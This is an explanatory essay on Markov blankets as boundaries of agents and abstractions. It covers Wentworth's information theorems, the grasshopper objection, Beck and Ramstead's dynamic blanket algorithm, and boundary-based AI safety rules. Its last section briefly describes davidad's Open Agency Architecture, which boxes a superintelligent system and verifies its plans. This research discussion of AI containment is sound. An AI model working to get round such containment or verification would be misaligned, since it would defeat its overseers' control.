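For example, let $M_0$ be a fair coin toss, and let each layer copy the one before with a 10% chance of error.

| Copies made | Chance that the latest copy is wrong | Information about the toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 |
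| 5 | 33.6% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 49.4% | 0.0001 |

After ten copies, a 1 implies about a 55% probability that the original was 1. After twenty, the probability is barely above 50%. The probabilities converge to even odds, so in the limit no constraint on the original remains. More careful copying only delays this. With a 1% chance of error at each step, 0.56 bits of information about the original remain after ten copies and 0.013 bits after a hundred.

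Suppose each message also contains a second coin toss, which every layer copies perfectly. That bit survives any number of layers, and after ten copies the message carries about 1.008 bits about the original pair of tosses. Wentworth's main point is that a single noisy step preserves some of the information, but over many steps information is either conserved almost perfectly or lost.

### The toaster and the box of gas

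Wentworth's first physical example is measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The blankets are successive layers of air around the toaster. The air cools predictably with distance, so anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it. Small air currents add noise that nobody can correct for. If they add noise at every layer, information about the toaster's temperature will also fade with distance, so the example fits the theorem only over moderate distances.

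Wentworth's other example, a sealed box of gas, fits better. The blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Molecules collide chaotically, so a tiny uncertainty about their positions soon becomes total uncertainty. The number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and Wentworth argues that only these facts about the gas today help to predict its state much later. They are equivalent to temperature, density and pressure, which physicists and engineers use to describe a gas.

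The constraint between two neighbouring layers does not have to be exact, and Wentworth gives an example in which it never is. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one and throws the old one away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. No layer determines the next, and any single string drifts further and further from the original length. But the average length of the $2^n$ strings in layer $n$ differs from the original by an error with standard deviation

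$$\sigma\sqrt{1-2^{-n}}$$

which never exceeds $\sigma$. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and their average is about as good a guide to the original as a single string cut directly from it. The information survives because the strings carry it redundantly, in many independent copies.

### From blankets to redundancy

The theorem gives one summary for each series of blankets. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting The Simpsons and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets that extend along the first beam preserve the cartoon, and blankets along the second preserve the heart rates. Wentworth agreed that different blankets can lead to different abstractions. Ideally, a theory meant to explain why minds converge would not depend on how someone chooses the blankets.

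In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tried to remove this dependence. He takes a collection of variables, picks one at random, and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times. Any information the final values still contain about the original ones must have been recorded in more than one place.

A spinning gear is an example. We can estimate how fast the whole gear is turning by measuring the atoms in any small patch of metal. If we discard one patch and resample it given the others, the other patches determine its speed, so the gear's speed is preserved. The exact thermal motion of a single atom is lost, because distant patches contain no information about it.

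Noise has the same effect here as in the chain. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, with a 10% chance of writing the wrong one. If we redraw the toss from the record, then the record from the new toss, and so on, each redrawn value is a copy of the previous one with a 10% chance of error. The tenth redrawn value has 0.008 bits of information about the original record.

Wentworth argues that any quantity carried through endless layers of blankets must be unchanged by this redrawing. The quantity can be calculated from each layer separately, so when we redraw a variable in one layer, the other layers still determine it. The quantities that redrawing leaves unchanged should therefore screen off distant parts of the system from each other for every series of non-overlapping nested blankets, including both beams from the house.

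This would improve considerably on the Telephone Theorem, but it is less well established. With finitely many variables and any noise, redrawing for long enough destroys all the information, so the argument needs infinitely many variables, and Wentworth left the details of the limit for a mathematician to work out. The argument also relies on an earlier claim in the same post, that direct interactions stay local once the surviving quantities are known. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth told them his proof sketch for that claim was incorrect and the claim might be false.

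### What the theorems do not establish

Chan, Lang and Jenner think abstractions are worth studying for alignment, but they object to treating these theorems as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The Telephone Theorem holds even for a chain that copies a thousand-page book perfectly forever, where the surviving "summary" is the whole book, so the theorem does not guarantee a small summary. Wentworth had written in the 2022 post that the existence of summaries much smaller than the system was "now basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with their size.

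This gap is serious because the summary's small size was supposed to explain why minds converge. If a lot of information survived at a distance, two minds with limited memory could keep different parts of it. The theorems also don't identify separate concepts. The speed and temperature of a gear both survive, but so does any weighted sum of the two, and no result explains why a mind would think in terms of speed and temperature instead of the sum. Finally, the theorems don't cover learning, so they can't show that any mind will learn what survives.

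Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that useful concepts capture information that matters at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, and information about it is lost in the limit of infinitely many layers.

They also object that whether a system contains redundant information depends on the variables used to describe it. Suppose that the positions of two particles are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The positions then share about 0.74 bits of information. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, these two numbers share no information. Similarly, the place of the blanket in the knee-jerk example depended on which variables the graph included.

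Finally, information theory does not account for how hard information is to use. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone without the key cannot read it. Two minds could hold the same information about the world in forms that neither could translate into the other's.

Wentworth accepted most of this. He agreed about translation and infinite limits, and said both had been a major focus of his recent work. He called his claim about small summaries too strong, and said he had relied on intuitions from physics. He defended his use of informal proofs by arguing that formalising the wrong version of an idea wastes effort. On the choice of variables, he replied that influence in our universe is local, which strongly favours dividing it into small patches of space and time. His critics answered that the centre of mass of a large number of particles is a perfectly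 reasonable variable, although it belongs to no single patch. Their example shows at least that locality does not settle the choice of variables unless something also rules out variables of this kind.

The hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim, as Wentworth says, and the evidence his critics collected in 2023 was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often learn similar features, and the chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use. But other researchers found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, could learn different ways of solving a simple algebra task. Wentworth also tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world on a grid, but by his account this basically failed. He reported better results with a network that generates images, but had not written up either experiment.

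### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the infinite chain with a question about two observers. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some observable things $X_1,\dots,X_n$, but each explains them with different latent variables, which are variables in a model that the observer does not see directly. When can Alice be sure that her latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be? She can be sure if $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

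- **Mediation.** The observables are independent of one another given $\Lambda$: $P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\lambda)=\prod_j P(x_j\mid\lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable is enough to determine $\Lambda$ on its own: $H(\Lambda\mid X_j)=0$ for every $j$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Anyone can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives them almost no information about a distant chunk.

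To prove this, suppose that Bob's variable mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that Alice's can be calculated from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. Given Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so Alice's result from $X_1$ is independent of her result from $X_2$. But the two results are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's variable is therefore constant given Bob's, so Bob's determines it. The guarantee requires Alice's variable to be redundant in this way, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, and Alice's would have to be a function of each.

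If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given either batch of tosses, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the other's majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

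The theorem addresses some of the earlier criticism. It needs no infinite limit, and it gives conditions under which two minds will, in some sense, have the same concept. But Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into observables, so the choice of variables remains a problem. The theorem also shows only that a translation between their concepts exists, not that either of them could carry it out. And a natural latent need not exist. If $X_1$ is a fair coin toss and $X_2$ is a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, only a constant can be calculated exactly from each variable separately, and a constant does not account for the 0.53 bits they share.

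The word "blanket" does not appear in the paper, but the mediation condition has the same form as Pearl's definition, with $\Lambda$ in place of the blanket. The difference is that $\Lambda$ no longer has to lie between the things it separates. For two chunks of a gas, for example, $\Lambda$ can be the temperature, which both chunks share.

The redundancy condition excludes even typical boundaries. In the earlier chain E → B → V, where each copy has a 10% error rate, B is a perfect Markov blanket between the environment and the interior. But someone who sees only the environment, or only the interior, still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B, so B fails the redundancy condition badly. A cell's surface would probably fail in the same way, because neither the surrounding fluid nor the chemistry inside determines its exact state.

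### The bacterium and the missing debt to Friston

Wentworth came to the subject through a living cell, which might suggest that he took the blanket from Friston. In the AXRP interview, he describes how the bacterium E. coli finds sugar. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. When the sugar concentration stops changing, an adaptation mechanism returns the number of groups to a baseline, so the number shows whether sugar is increasing or decreasing. If sugar is increasing, the bacterium keeps swimming. Otherwise, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

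Filan remarked that the cell makes use of having a boundary, and Wentworth agreed. Friston could have used the same example, with the surface molecules as sensory states and the swimming as action. But Wentworth's point is that biologists talk about the bacterium as if it had goals and a model of its surroundings, while their equations describe only chemistry, and he does not think anyone knows how to derive the goals from the equations. Friston's theory is meant to do this, but Wentworth mentions neither Friston nor free energy.

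Wentworth names biology, economics and machine learning as his main sources of inspiration. He adds that neuroscience can lead people to similar intuitions, but that he hasn't spent much time on it. He uses Markov blankets only to define what "far away" means. He says that physics contains no fundamental barrier between an agent and its environment, and calls the boundary "essentially an abstraction boundary". On this view, an agent is a high-level summary, and its boundary should follow from a theory of summaries.

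The other works suggest that the concept came from Pearl. Wentworth introduced the nested blankets as a term from causal models, and *Natural Latents* cites Pearl's textbook on causality but nothing by Friston. Wentworth may still have read Friston, and he discussed blankets around agents more directly in a later reply to Demski. But the theory of natural abstractions doesn't depend on Friston's work.

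### What the nested blankets have in common with Friston's

Wentworth's blankets are Pearl blankets, in Bruineberg and colleagues' sense, and keep little of what Friston added. His causal graph runs through time, which partly meets the first of Friston's five commitments, but his blankets do not have to last. For example, a snapshot of a gas, which includes every molecule in the box, is a blanket for a single moment.

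Wentworth's blankets are not divided into sensory and active parts. Each arrow in the graph has a direction, but the theorem treats everything that crosses a cut as one message. The chain of messages works as well in reverse, since $M_0$ contains as much information about $M_n$ as $M_n$ does about $M_0$.

Wentworth's construction faintly resembles Friston's claim that the inside infers the outside. The quantity $f_n(M_n)$ is a probability distribution over hidden states given the state of a blanket, much like the beliefs in later versions of Friston's theory. However, $f_n(M_n)$ is what an ideal observer could calculate from the blanket. Wentworth does not suggest that an object's surroundings hold beliefs about it, or claim that anything persists by minimising free energy.

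Wentworth takes the information that gets through the blankets to be real, rather than treating any blanket as the real boundary of a thing. He can draw the layers wherever he likes, as long as each one cuts the graph. He thinks many kinds of mind would find that a gas has a temperature, wherever they drew their layers. The objection about the choice of variables therefore affects his theory differently from Friston's. If the location of a blanket depends on the model, Friston's theory no longer gives the organism a real boundary, whereas Wentworth's is weakened only if the information that gets through the layers also changes.

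## Whether a Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves

Pearl's rule finds the blanket of any node in a graph, but a grasshopper is not a node in a graph of physical quantities. It moves, and where it goes next depends on what it sees and hears. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that every attempt to represent an agent's boundary with a Markov blanket, including Friston's and Critch's, fails for this reason. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, another alignment researcher. Demski withdrew his conclusion after a reply from Wentworth, but their exchange left some problems unsolved, and active inference researchers have met much the same problems.

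### The grasshopper

Suppose that each node in a model is a physical property of one small region of space during one short interval, such as the temperature of a cubic millimetre of air at noon. A grasshopper in the middle of a lawn will hop left or right, depending on the stimuli that reach it. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so a blanket meant to enclose all of the grasshopper and nothing else has to do so whichever way the grasshopper hops.

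No set of regions exactly follows a grasshopper that could hop along either of two paths. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which presents his view as an imaginary conversation, describes the two options. A blanket that encloses both possible paths also encloses empty air. A blanket that encloses only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper ends at the hop and misses the grasshopper from then on.

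The problem gets worse with time. Suppose the grasshopper hops one place to the left or right at every step. After $n$ hops it could be in any of $n+1$ places, so over ten hops it might occupy any of 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 regions of spacetime. It actually occupies 11, so five-sixths of the regions counted as the agent don't contain it. The grasshopper is certain to occupy only the region where it started.

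The problem arises when an object's path depends on outside stimuli, as it does for almost everything we would call an agent. Demski accepts that we can draw a blanket around something that sits still or moves with a predictable direction and speed, because we know in advance which regions it will occupy.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait until the grasshopper has hopped and then draw the blanket, because a blanket describes the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. If we condition on the whole history of the lawn, every variable is independent of every other, since nothing remains to be learned. Any random half of the lawn would then be as good a blanket as the grasshopper's skin.

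The model could also have one node for each moment of the grasshopper's life, or one for each of its neurons, wherever the grasshopper is. Pearl's rule then gives a valid blanket. But the modeler must already know which parts of the world are the grasshopper, so the blanket doesn't help identify it.

In the imaginary conversation, Demski knows of no framework that does better. He mentions active inference, which he thinks makes the same mistake, and two of Garrabrant's theories, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. He sees no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical structure could not exist. Three other alignment researchers told the conversation's writer that they did not understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

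### Blankets that are not sets of nodes

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket, which he called a structural Markov blanket, was too narrow. A structural blanket is a set of nodes that cuts a given graph in two. For agents, Wentworth expected the relevant notion to be more general, so that any random variable, even one that is not a node or a set of nodes, could be a blanket if two groups of variables are independent of each other once its value is known.

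Demski's illustration was the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it. For the grasshopper, let $X$ be the side it hops to, L or R, and let $T_L$ and $T_R$ be the temperatures at the two landing places. The temperature of its skin after the hop is then

$$T_X=\begin{cases}T_L & \text{if } X=L\\ T_R & \text{if } X=R\end{cases}$$

This is a valid random variable, because every possible history of the lawn gives it exactly one value, but no single node in the graph corresponds to it. A blanket made of such variables moves with the grasshopper and encloses no empty air.

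Demski accepted the point and marked his post as no longer endorsed, explaining that he had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model of the world. Eisenstat's argument still works against structural blankets, which are the kind that Pearl's rule produces and that Friston used in his simulated soup, where he picked out a fixed set of particles. But the argument does not show that agents lack blankets.

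Wentworth thought his argument had not been challenged hard enough, so he supplied the objection he had expected from Demski. To know which variables, or which function of them, make up the blanket, we presumably need to know where the agent will be, which means we have already conditioned on something. Wentworth still thought that agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but he concluded that the simplest version of the idea was missing something about the agent's location.

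Demski disagreed with this objection, though it was aimed at the view of someone he had earlier argued against. In his view, a person can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. This seems right as far as it goes, since the formula for $T_X$ is the same whether the grasshopper is on the left or the right. But the formula contains $X$, and something has to supply its value.

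The blanket must also include the agent's location or enough information to recover it. Suppose the grasshopper remembers which way it hopped and its landing flattens the grass. If the two directions are equally likely, the memory inside and the grass outside share one bit of information. Conditioning on skin temperature does not remove that bit if both sides of the lawn are equally warm. Adding the location $X$ to the blanket removes it, as does adding a record of how the legs pushed off.

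Adding only the location to the blanket can make the inside and outside more dependent on each other, because both affect where the grasshopper hops. Suppose its mood and a nearby noise are independent fair bits, and it hops right if they differ and left if they match. Anyone who knows the direction and the mood can work out the noise, so once the direction is known, mood and noise share one bit of information. If the blanket also includes the signal from the grasshopper's ears, the noise is already known and the shared bit disappears. A blanket that follows an agent therefore needs to include both its location and its senses.

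### Recovering input and output

Demski reported that Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. A structural blanket comes from a causal graph, so we can see which arrows run into and out of it, but a general blanket has no such arrows. Demski had aimed his post mainly at Critch, who wants a boundary with causal properties so that he can talk about an agent's inputs and outputs. Demski wanted the same but did not see how to get it from variables unrelated to a causal graph.

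A participant in the discussion suggested building a second causal model on top of the physical one. The upper model would contain variables such as the grasshopper's mood and skin temperature, each calculated from the physical state of the lawn, possibly in a complicated way. The two models are consistent if intervening on the lawn and then translating the result into the upper model gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention there.

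This would give the moving skin real causes and effects, but the condition is hard to meet. We could raise the grasshopper's skin temperature to 30 degrees with a lamp or a warm stone. The lamp also dazzles the grasshopper, so it may hop away from the lamp but stay on the stone. "Set the skin temperature to 30 degrees" then has no single effect in the upper model, and we would have to add lighting as a variable. If we need enough such variables, the upper model will be nearly as complicated as the lawn.

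### Whether Critch has a Markov blanket at all

Another reader pointed out that Critch calculates the boundary from the whole state of the world, as $B_t=f(W_t)$, so it can depend on that state and is not a fixed set of nodes. Its value could be a list of 0s and 1s that marks which places belong to the boundary at that moment. The reader thought that only a boundary that depends on the state could work in a physical model, where the same local laws hold everywhere and so don't pick out an agent.

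Demski answered that, as far as he understood it, Critch's construction isn't a Markov blanket anyway, because it concerns approximate boundaries to information, not exact independence. He thought Critch perhaps should not have used the name, but said he might be missing something. He also asked how to define conditional independence for a boundary whose variables depend on the state of the world, and guessed that the answer would amount to Wentworth's proposal.

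Demski is right about the name under Pearl's definition. But Critch's definition has an exact case, in which infiltration and exfiltration are zero and the histories of the inside and outside can be independent given the boundary's history. I would call Critch's boundary an approximate general blanket. Demski's guess also seems correct, because a function of the state of the world is a random variable, and conditional independence is already defined for random variables.

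Whether Critch's measures penalise movement depends on which variable includes the agent's location. His four variables together have to determine the entire state of the world, so at least one of them must include the grasshopper's location. Suppose the viscera include it, and a gust of wind that the skin has not yet registered moves the grasshopper with a probability of one half. The gust changes the viscera directly, so it causes one bit of infiltration. If the location is part of the environment instead, the gust changes only the environment, which Critch allows. The grasshopper can still change its own location through its legs, which belong to the active boundary, and neither kind of movement causes a leak in either direction.

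A suitable function $f$ can follow a grasshopper, but Critch does not say how to find such a function. The reader's list of 0s and 1s would have to come from a rule that recognises grasshoppers, or agents in general.

### Flames, waves and membranes

A grasshopper takes most of its matter along when it hops, but the water in a wave mostly stays where it is while the wave moves on, and a flame consists of different gas from one moment to the next. For this reason, Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, and contrasted it with the surface of a cell.

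A Markov blanket made of particular molecules will scatter long before the organism dies. Cells constantly take in pieces of their membrane and replace them with new ones. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes and uses the turnover to move. The enzymes inside a cell also last much less time than the cell does.

A defender of Friston can say that the blanket consists of functional parts, such as "the membrane", whatever they are made of. This leads back to Eisenstat's dilemma. If the nodes are molecules, the blanket does not stay with the cell. If one node is the membrane itself, somebody has already identified the membrane despite its changing molecules, and it is less clear what the blanket adds.

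Clark considers the harder case of a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. The caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly flies and looks for nectar, so no stable blanket lasts through the animal's life. But the caterpillar has not dispersed or died. Its genes control the change, and researchers can prevent it by blocking those genes. Clark concludes that we should identify the animal with the whole process, which builds and rebuilds its own boundaries. That seems a sensible way to think about butterflies, but it gives no procedure for deciding which boundaries belong to the same process.

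Beck and Ramstead trace these difficulties to the assumption that a blanket must consist of the same elements throughout. They consider this assumption both too strict and too loose. Under it, the flame on a burning fuse doesn't count as a thing, because it keeps moving to new material, but any stretch of unburnt fuse does, because the same pieces stay inside it and at its ends. They propose dynamic blankets, whose elements can change from moment to moment.

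Even fixed blankets are abundant, and allowing blankets to move makes them far more numerous. Beck and Ramstead point out that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, and that a blanket can be in several disconnected pieces. A theory of objects therefore needs some principle for choosing among blankets. Beck and Ramstead also say that the intersection of any two blankets is a blanket, which is false in general. In the sprinkler network, the blanket of season is rain and sprinkler, and the blanket of slipperiness is wetness. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set does not separate season and slipperiness from the other variables, though the union of the two blankets does.

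They take the best division of a system into objects, boundaries and environment to be the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

### Dynamic blanket detection

Beck and Ramstead turned this principle into an algorithm. It receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the velocities of particles or the temperatures at points along a fuse. It then estimates two kinds of hidden quantity:

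- A few **large-scale variables** summarise the environment ($s$), the boundary ($b$) and the inside of the object ($z$). Each can have several components.
- A **label** $\omega_i(t)$ for each element $i$ at each time $t$ marks the element as environment, boundary or inside. The label determines which of the large-scale variables accounts for that element's measurements.

The model imposes a blanket on both the large-scale dynamics and the labels. In the dynamics, $s$ and $z$ influence each other only through $b$. Similarly, an element's label can change between environment and boundary or between boundary and inside, but never between environment and inside in a single step.

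The following probabilities, made up for illustration, obey that rule.

| Label now | Environment next | Boundary next | Inside next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Boundary | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Inside | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An element in the environment cannot move inside the object in one step. It must first become part of the boundary, so the probability that it is inside after two steps is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A sugar molecule entering a cell fits this pattern. The object can exchange all its matter in this way because it is identified by its large-scale variables rather than by a list of elements.

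Labels and large-scale variables depend on each other. If we knew which points on a fuse belonged to the flame, we could estimate the state of the flame by combining their measurements. If we knew the state of the flame, we could tell which points belonged to it. The algorithm begins with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. It holds the estimates of the large-scale variables fixed and calculates the probability of each label for every element at every time.
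2. It holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates the large-scale variables over the whole recording, using later measurements as well as earlier ones.
3. It updates the parameters, such as the strength of each influence and the probabilities in the table, and starts again.

This is variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, a standard way to approximate a calculation that is too hard to do exactly. Each label can also have several roles. For example, burnt and unburnt fuse can both be labelled environment although they behave differently.

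The algorithm can reach different answers from different starting points, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem. They kept the run with the highest lower bound on the probability of the data, a bound that rises with accuracy and falls with complexity. This bound is the negative of a free energy, but the free energy is a property of the modeller's description of the flame, not of the flame. Beck and Ramstead accordingly claim that labelling something as an object minimises the surprise of whoever does the labelling, whereas the usual claim is that things themselves minimise surprise. They add that the labels need have no metaphysical significance. In Bruineberg and colleagues' terms, Beck and Ramstead use a Pearl blanket to find an object.

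### Four small tests

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and the Lorenz attractor. Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When one swings in and hits the row, the ball at the far end swings out. The flame moves along the fuse at a speed that depends on the supply of fuel and oxygen. The Lorenz attractor is the path of a single point that circles one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to another.

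| Simulation | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, commonest result | moving balls, on either side | balls in the moment of collision | balls at rest |
| Cradle, next commonest | moving balls on one side | balls at rest | moving balls on the other side |
| Fuse | the flame | its front and back edges | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | the point near one centre | the point while it switches | the point near the other centre |

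The most common result for Newton's cradle is the clearest success. The object passes from the ball on the left to the ball on the right, although neither ball crosses the row. An earlier method, which finds fixed blankets from the forces between the balls, always picks out an object centred on the middle ball, however many balls are swinging. But in the most common result, the boundary contains no balls most of the time, which would be strange if the object were a cell.

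For the fuse, the algorithm learned from 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time, which makes 160,000 labels per flame. It followed flames that sped up and slowed down, and when a flame went out, the object it had identified disappeared. The flame is an example of something Friston had said could not have a blanket. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

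The large-scale variable for the flame's inside followed the release of heat and had little to do with the flame's position. The environment's large-scale variable followed the position best. Beck and Ramstead present this as a surprise, and as support for paying more attention to the environment in active inference. It matches the result with Critch's four variables, where a grasshopper's location causes no leak if the location is counted as part of the environment.

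The Lorenz result is more worrying because the algorithm finds an object, a boundary and an environment in a system that contains a single point, where nothing is inside or outside anything else. It does this by giving the point different labels at different times. Beck and Ramstead interpret the boundary as a phase transition in which one object changes its identity. That is a reasonable way to divide the point's path, but it means the algorithm's "objects" include conditions a thing can be in.

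The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another at different distances. Disordered particles form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating structures like flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels from nucleus to organelle to membrane and back.

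These labels describe the cell's parts and stages fairly well, but the algorithm did not identify the cell as a single object bounded by its membrane. It also gave the membrane a new label once the flagella appeared, so it would probably treat Clark's caterpillar and butterfly as two different objects. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wanted to protect the animal, for example, would need to know that the caterpillar and the butterfly are the same individual.

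Beck and Ramstead say that their algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction", for two reasons. It assumes that the large-scale variables influence one another linearly, so it treats every non-linear effect as noise. It also assumes, to simplify the calculation, that the boundary's state does not affect how the labels change. Without new measurements, the labels therefore soon become uninformative, so the algorithm can follow a flame while it is being measured but quickly loses it afterwards. With the probabilities in the table above, any element would have about a 40% chance of being environment, 20% of being boundary and 40% of being inside after a hundred steps, whatever its initial label.

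The tests are also small simulations, and Beck and Ramstead set the number of variables, roles and permitted objects by hand. They judge the results mainly by whether the labels look sensible to people.

### Finding an object or assuming one

The algorithm counters the part of Eisenstat's argument that Demski retracted. A blanket can follow something that moves unpredictably, because the algorithm treats the blanket's membership as uncertain and estimates it. The labels encode the agent's location, which was Wentworth's missing piece, so no fixed set of nodes has to contain the grasshopper wherever it hops.

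The other half of the dilemma is whether a model that can follow the agent already contains it. Beck and Ramstead's model starts with variables for an inside, a boundary and an environment, and the zeros that separate the inside from the environment are built in before the algorithm receives any data. The model therefore assumes that the world contains blanketed objects, and the algorithm infers where they are.

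I don't think this makes the algorithm circular, since working out where they are is most of what Eisenstat argued a blanket could not help with. Beck and Ramstead did not specify which points on the fuse were burning, or that the algorithm should look for a flame. A person looking for a cat in a photograph also has to assume that there may be a cat. But it is unclear how much the blanket contributes, because the algorithm chooses among the candidates by parsimony. Points on a fuse that heat up and burn together might get the same label under any method that looks for simple groups. Running the algorithm again without the zeros would show whether the blanket matters, but Beck and Ramstead do not report such a comparison.

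Raja and colleagues, whose critique Beck and Ramstead hoped to answer, argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The detection algorithm does not fully escape this objection, because the perceiving is done by an observer who has measurements of every element and a model of what an object is. The algorithm also does not distinguish agents from other objects, such as flames. The LessWrong post *understanding agency through markov blankets* makes the same point about a rock, which has fairly clear boundaries but is not an agent.

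Demski's question about input and output also remains partly open. Beck and Ramstead note that if we can split the boundary into sensory and active parts, we can calculate the object's policy, the probabilities of its actions given what it has sensed so far. But the large-scale boundary in their algorithm has no such split. The inside and the environment can both influence the same component of $b$, making it a collider.

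For example, suppose that $s$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that the next value of $b$ is their sum plus noise of variance 1. Given that value, $s$ and $z$ have a correlation of −0.5 and share about 0.21 bits of information. So the algorithm guarantees that the inside and the environment don't influence each other directly, but not that they are independent given the boundary. The tests do not measure how much information the two sides still share.

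Neither an independent test of the algorithm nor Beck and Ramstead's planned non-linear version seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) instead defines a blanket density that varies from point to point in space, and presents the free energy principle as an effect of that density. This might suit things with vague edges, but it doesn't test the labels.

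## The Markov blanket as a membrane that AI systems should respect

Critch's definition measures how much the outside world affects a living system without passing through its senses, but it does not oblige anyone to limit that effect. Chris Lakin, who posts on LessWrong as Chipmonk, turned it into a rule in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023). He defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, and he wants AI systems to respect these blankets.

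An AI system could follow such a rule without knowing what people want. It would only have to find each person's blanket and avoid acting on the inside except through the senses. An earlier version of the post included the underlying hypothesis that most, and perhaps all, active harm from AI is a forceful violation of the causal separation between people and their surroundings. For example, murder violates a physical boundary, and mind control violates an informational one. Lakin later removed the passage, saying that the post no longer needed it and that boundaries have other uses.

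### From a measurement to a rule

Lakin describes a human, a boundary and an environment as three Markov chains running side by side, with the boundary in the middle. Unlike Critch, he does not divide the boundary into active and passive parts, though he says a more thorough version would.

This simplification changes what counts as a violation. Suppose someone forces a man's finger down on a trigger. For Critch, this is infiltration, because the finger belongs to the active boundary and the environment is acting on it directly. In Lakin's diagram, the finger is part of a boundary that the environment may influence, so forcing it down is not a violation.

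Neither diagram implies that anyone should leave blankets alone. In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) argues for respecting them because organisms already work to reduce their own leaks, which Lakin calls "de-embedding". A bacterium controls what enters and leaves through its ion channels, and an agent that fails to keep its distance from threats dies. But a bacterium's efforts to keep out an antibiotic give a doctor no reason to withhold it. The rule of respecting blankets also needs the premise that whatever is inside the blanket matters morally, which Lakin supplies by applying the rule to humans.

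Lakin argues for the word "membrane" in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023). In everyday speech, a boundary is often a rule that one person sets for others, as when someone complains that yelling "crosses my boundaries". It can also be an inert line, such as a border on a map. Lakin uses "membrane" for something the system itself maintains, like the membrane of a bacterium or the territory that an army defends. He therefore cannot find a membrane in "work/life balance", one of Critch's examples.

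Critch considered the term "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because of its connection with social norms. In a comment on Lakin's post, he explains that LessWrong readers paid too little attention to how often social norms concern when and how to cross a boundary.

### What davidad wanted from boundaries

David Dalrymple (davidad) wanted boundaries for an AI safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the plan keeps a superintelligent system in a box and uses only its plans for limited tasks, after verifying that they meet safety criteria. For those criteria, davidad proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" that people can find a set of features they understand, such that a future in which all the features stay near zero is achievable and very probably safe from existential catastrophe. Boundary violations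 were his main candidate for these features. He described defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as far less ambitious than "human values".

The rule was meant to cover only some harms. Two writers who explained the plan noted that it could cover violence and pandemics but would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, which happens inside the blanket.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that an AI would also need separate goals such as clean water and clean air. He finds the single clock in the current mathematics inadequate and would rather use only the order in which events can cause one another.

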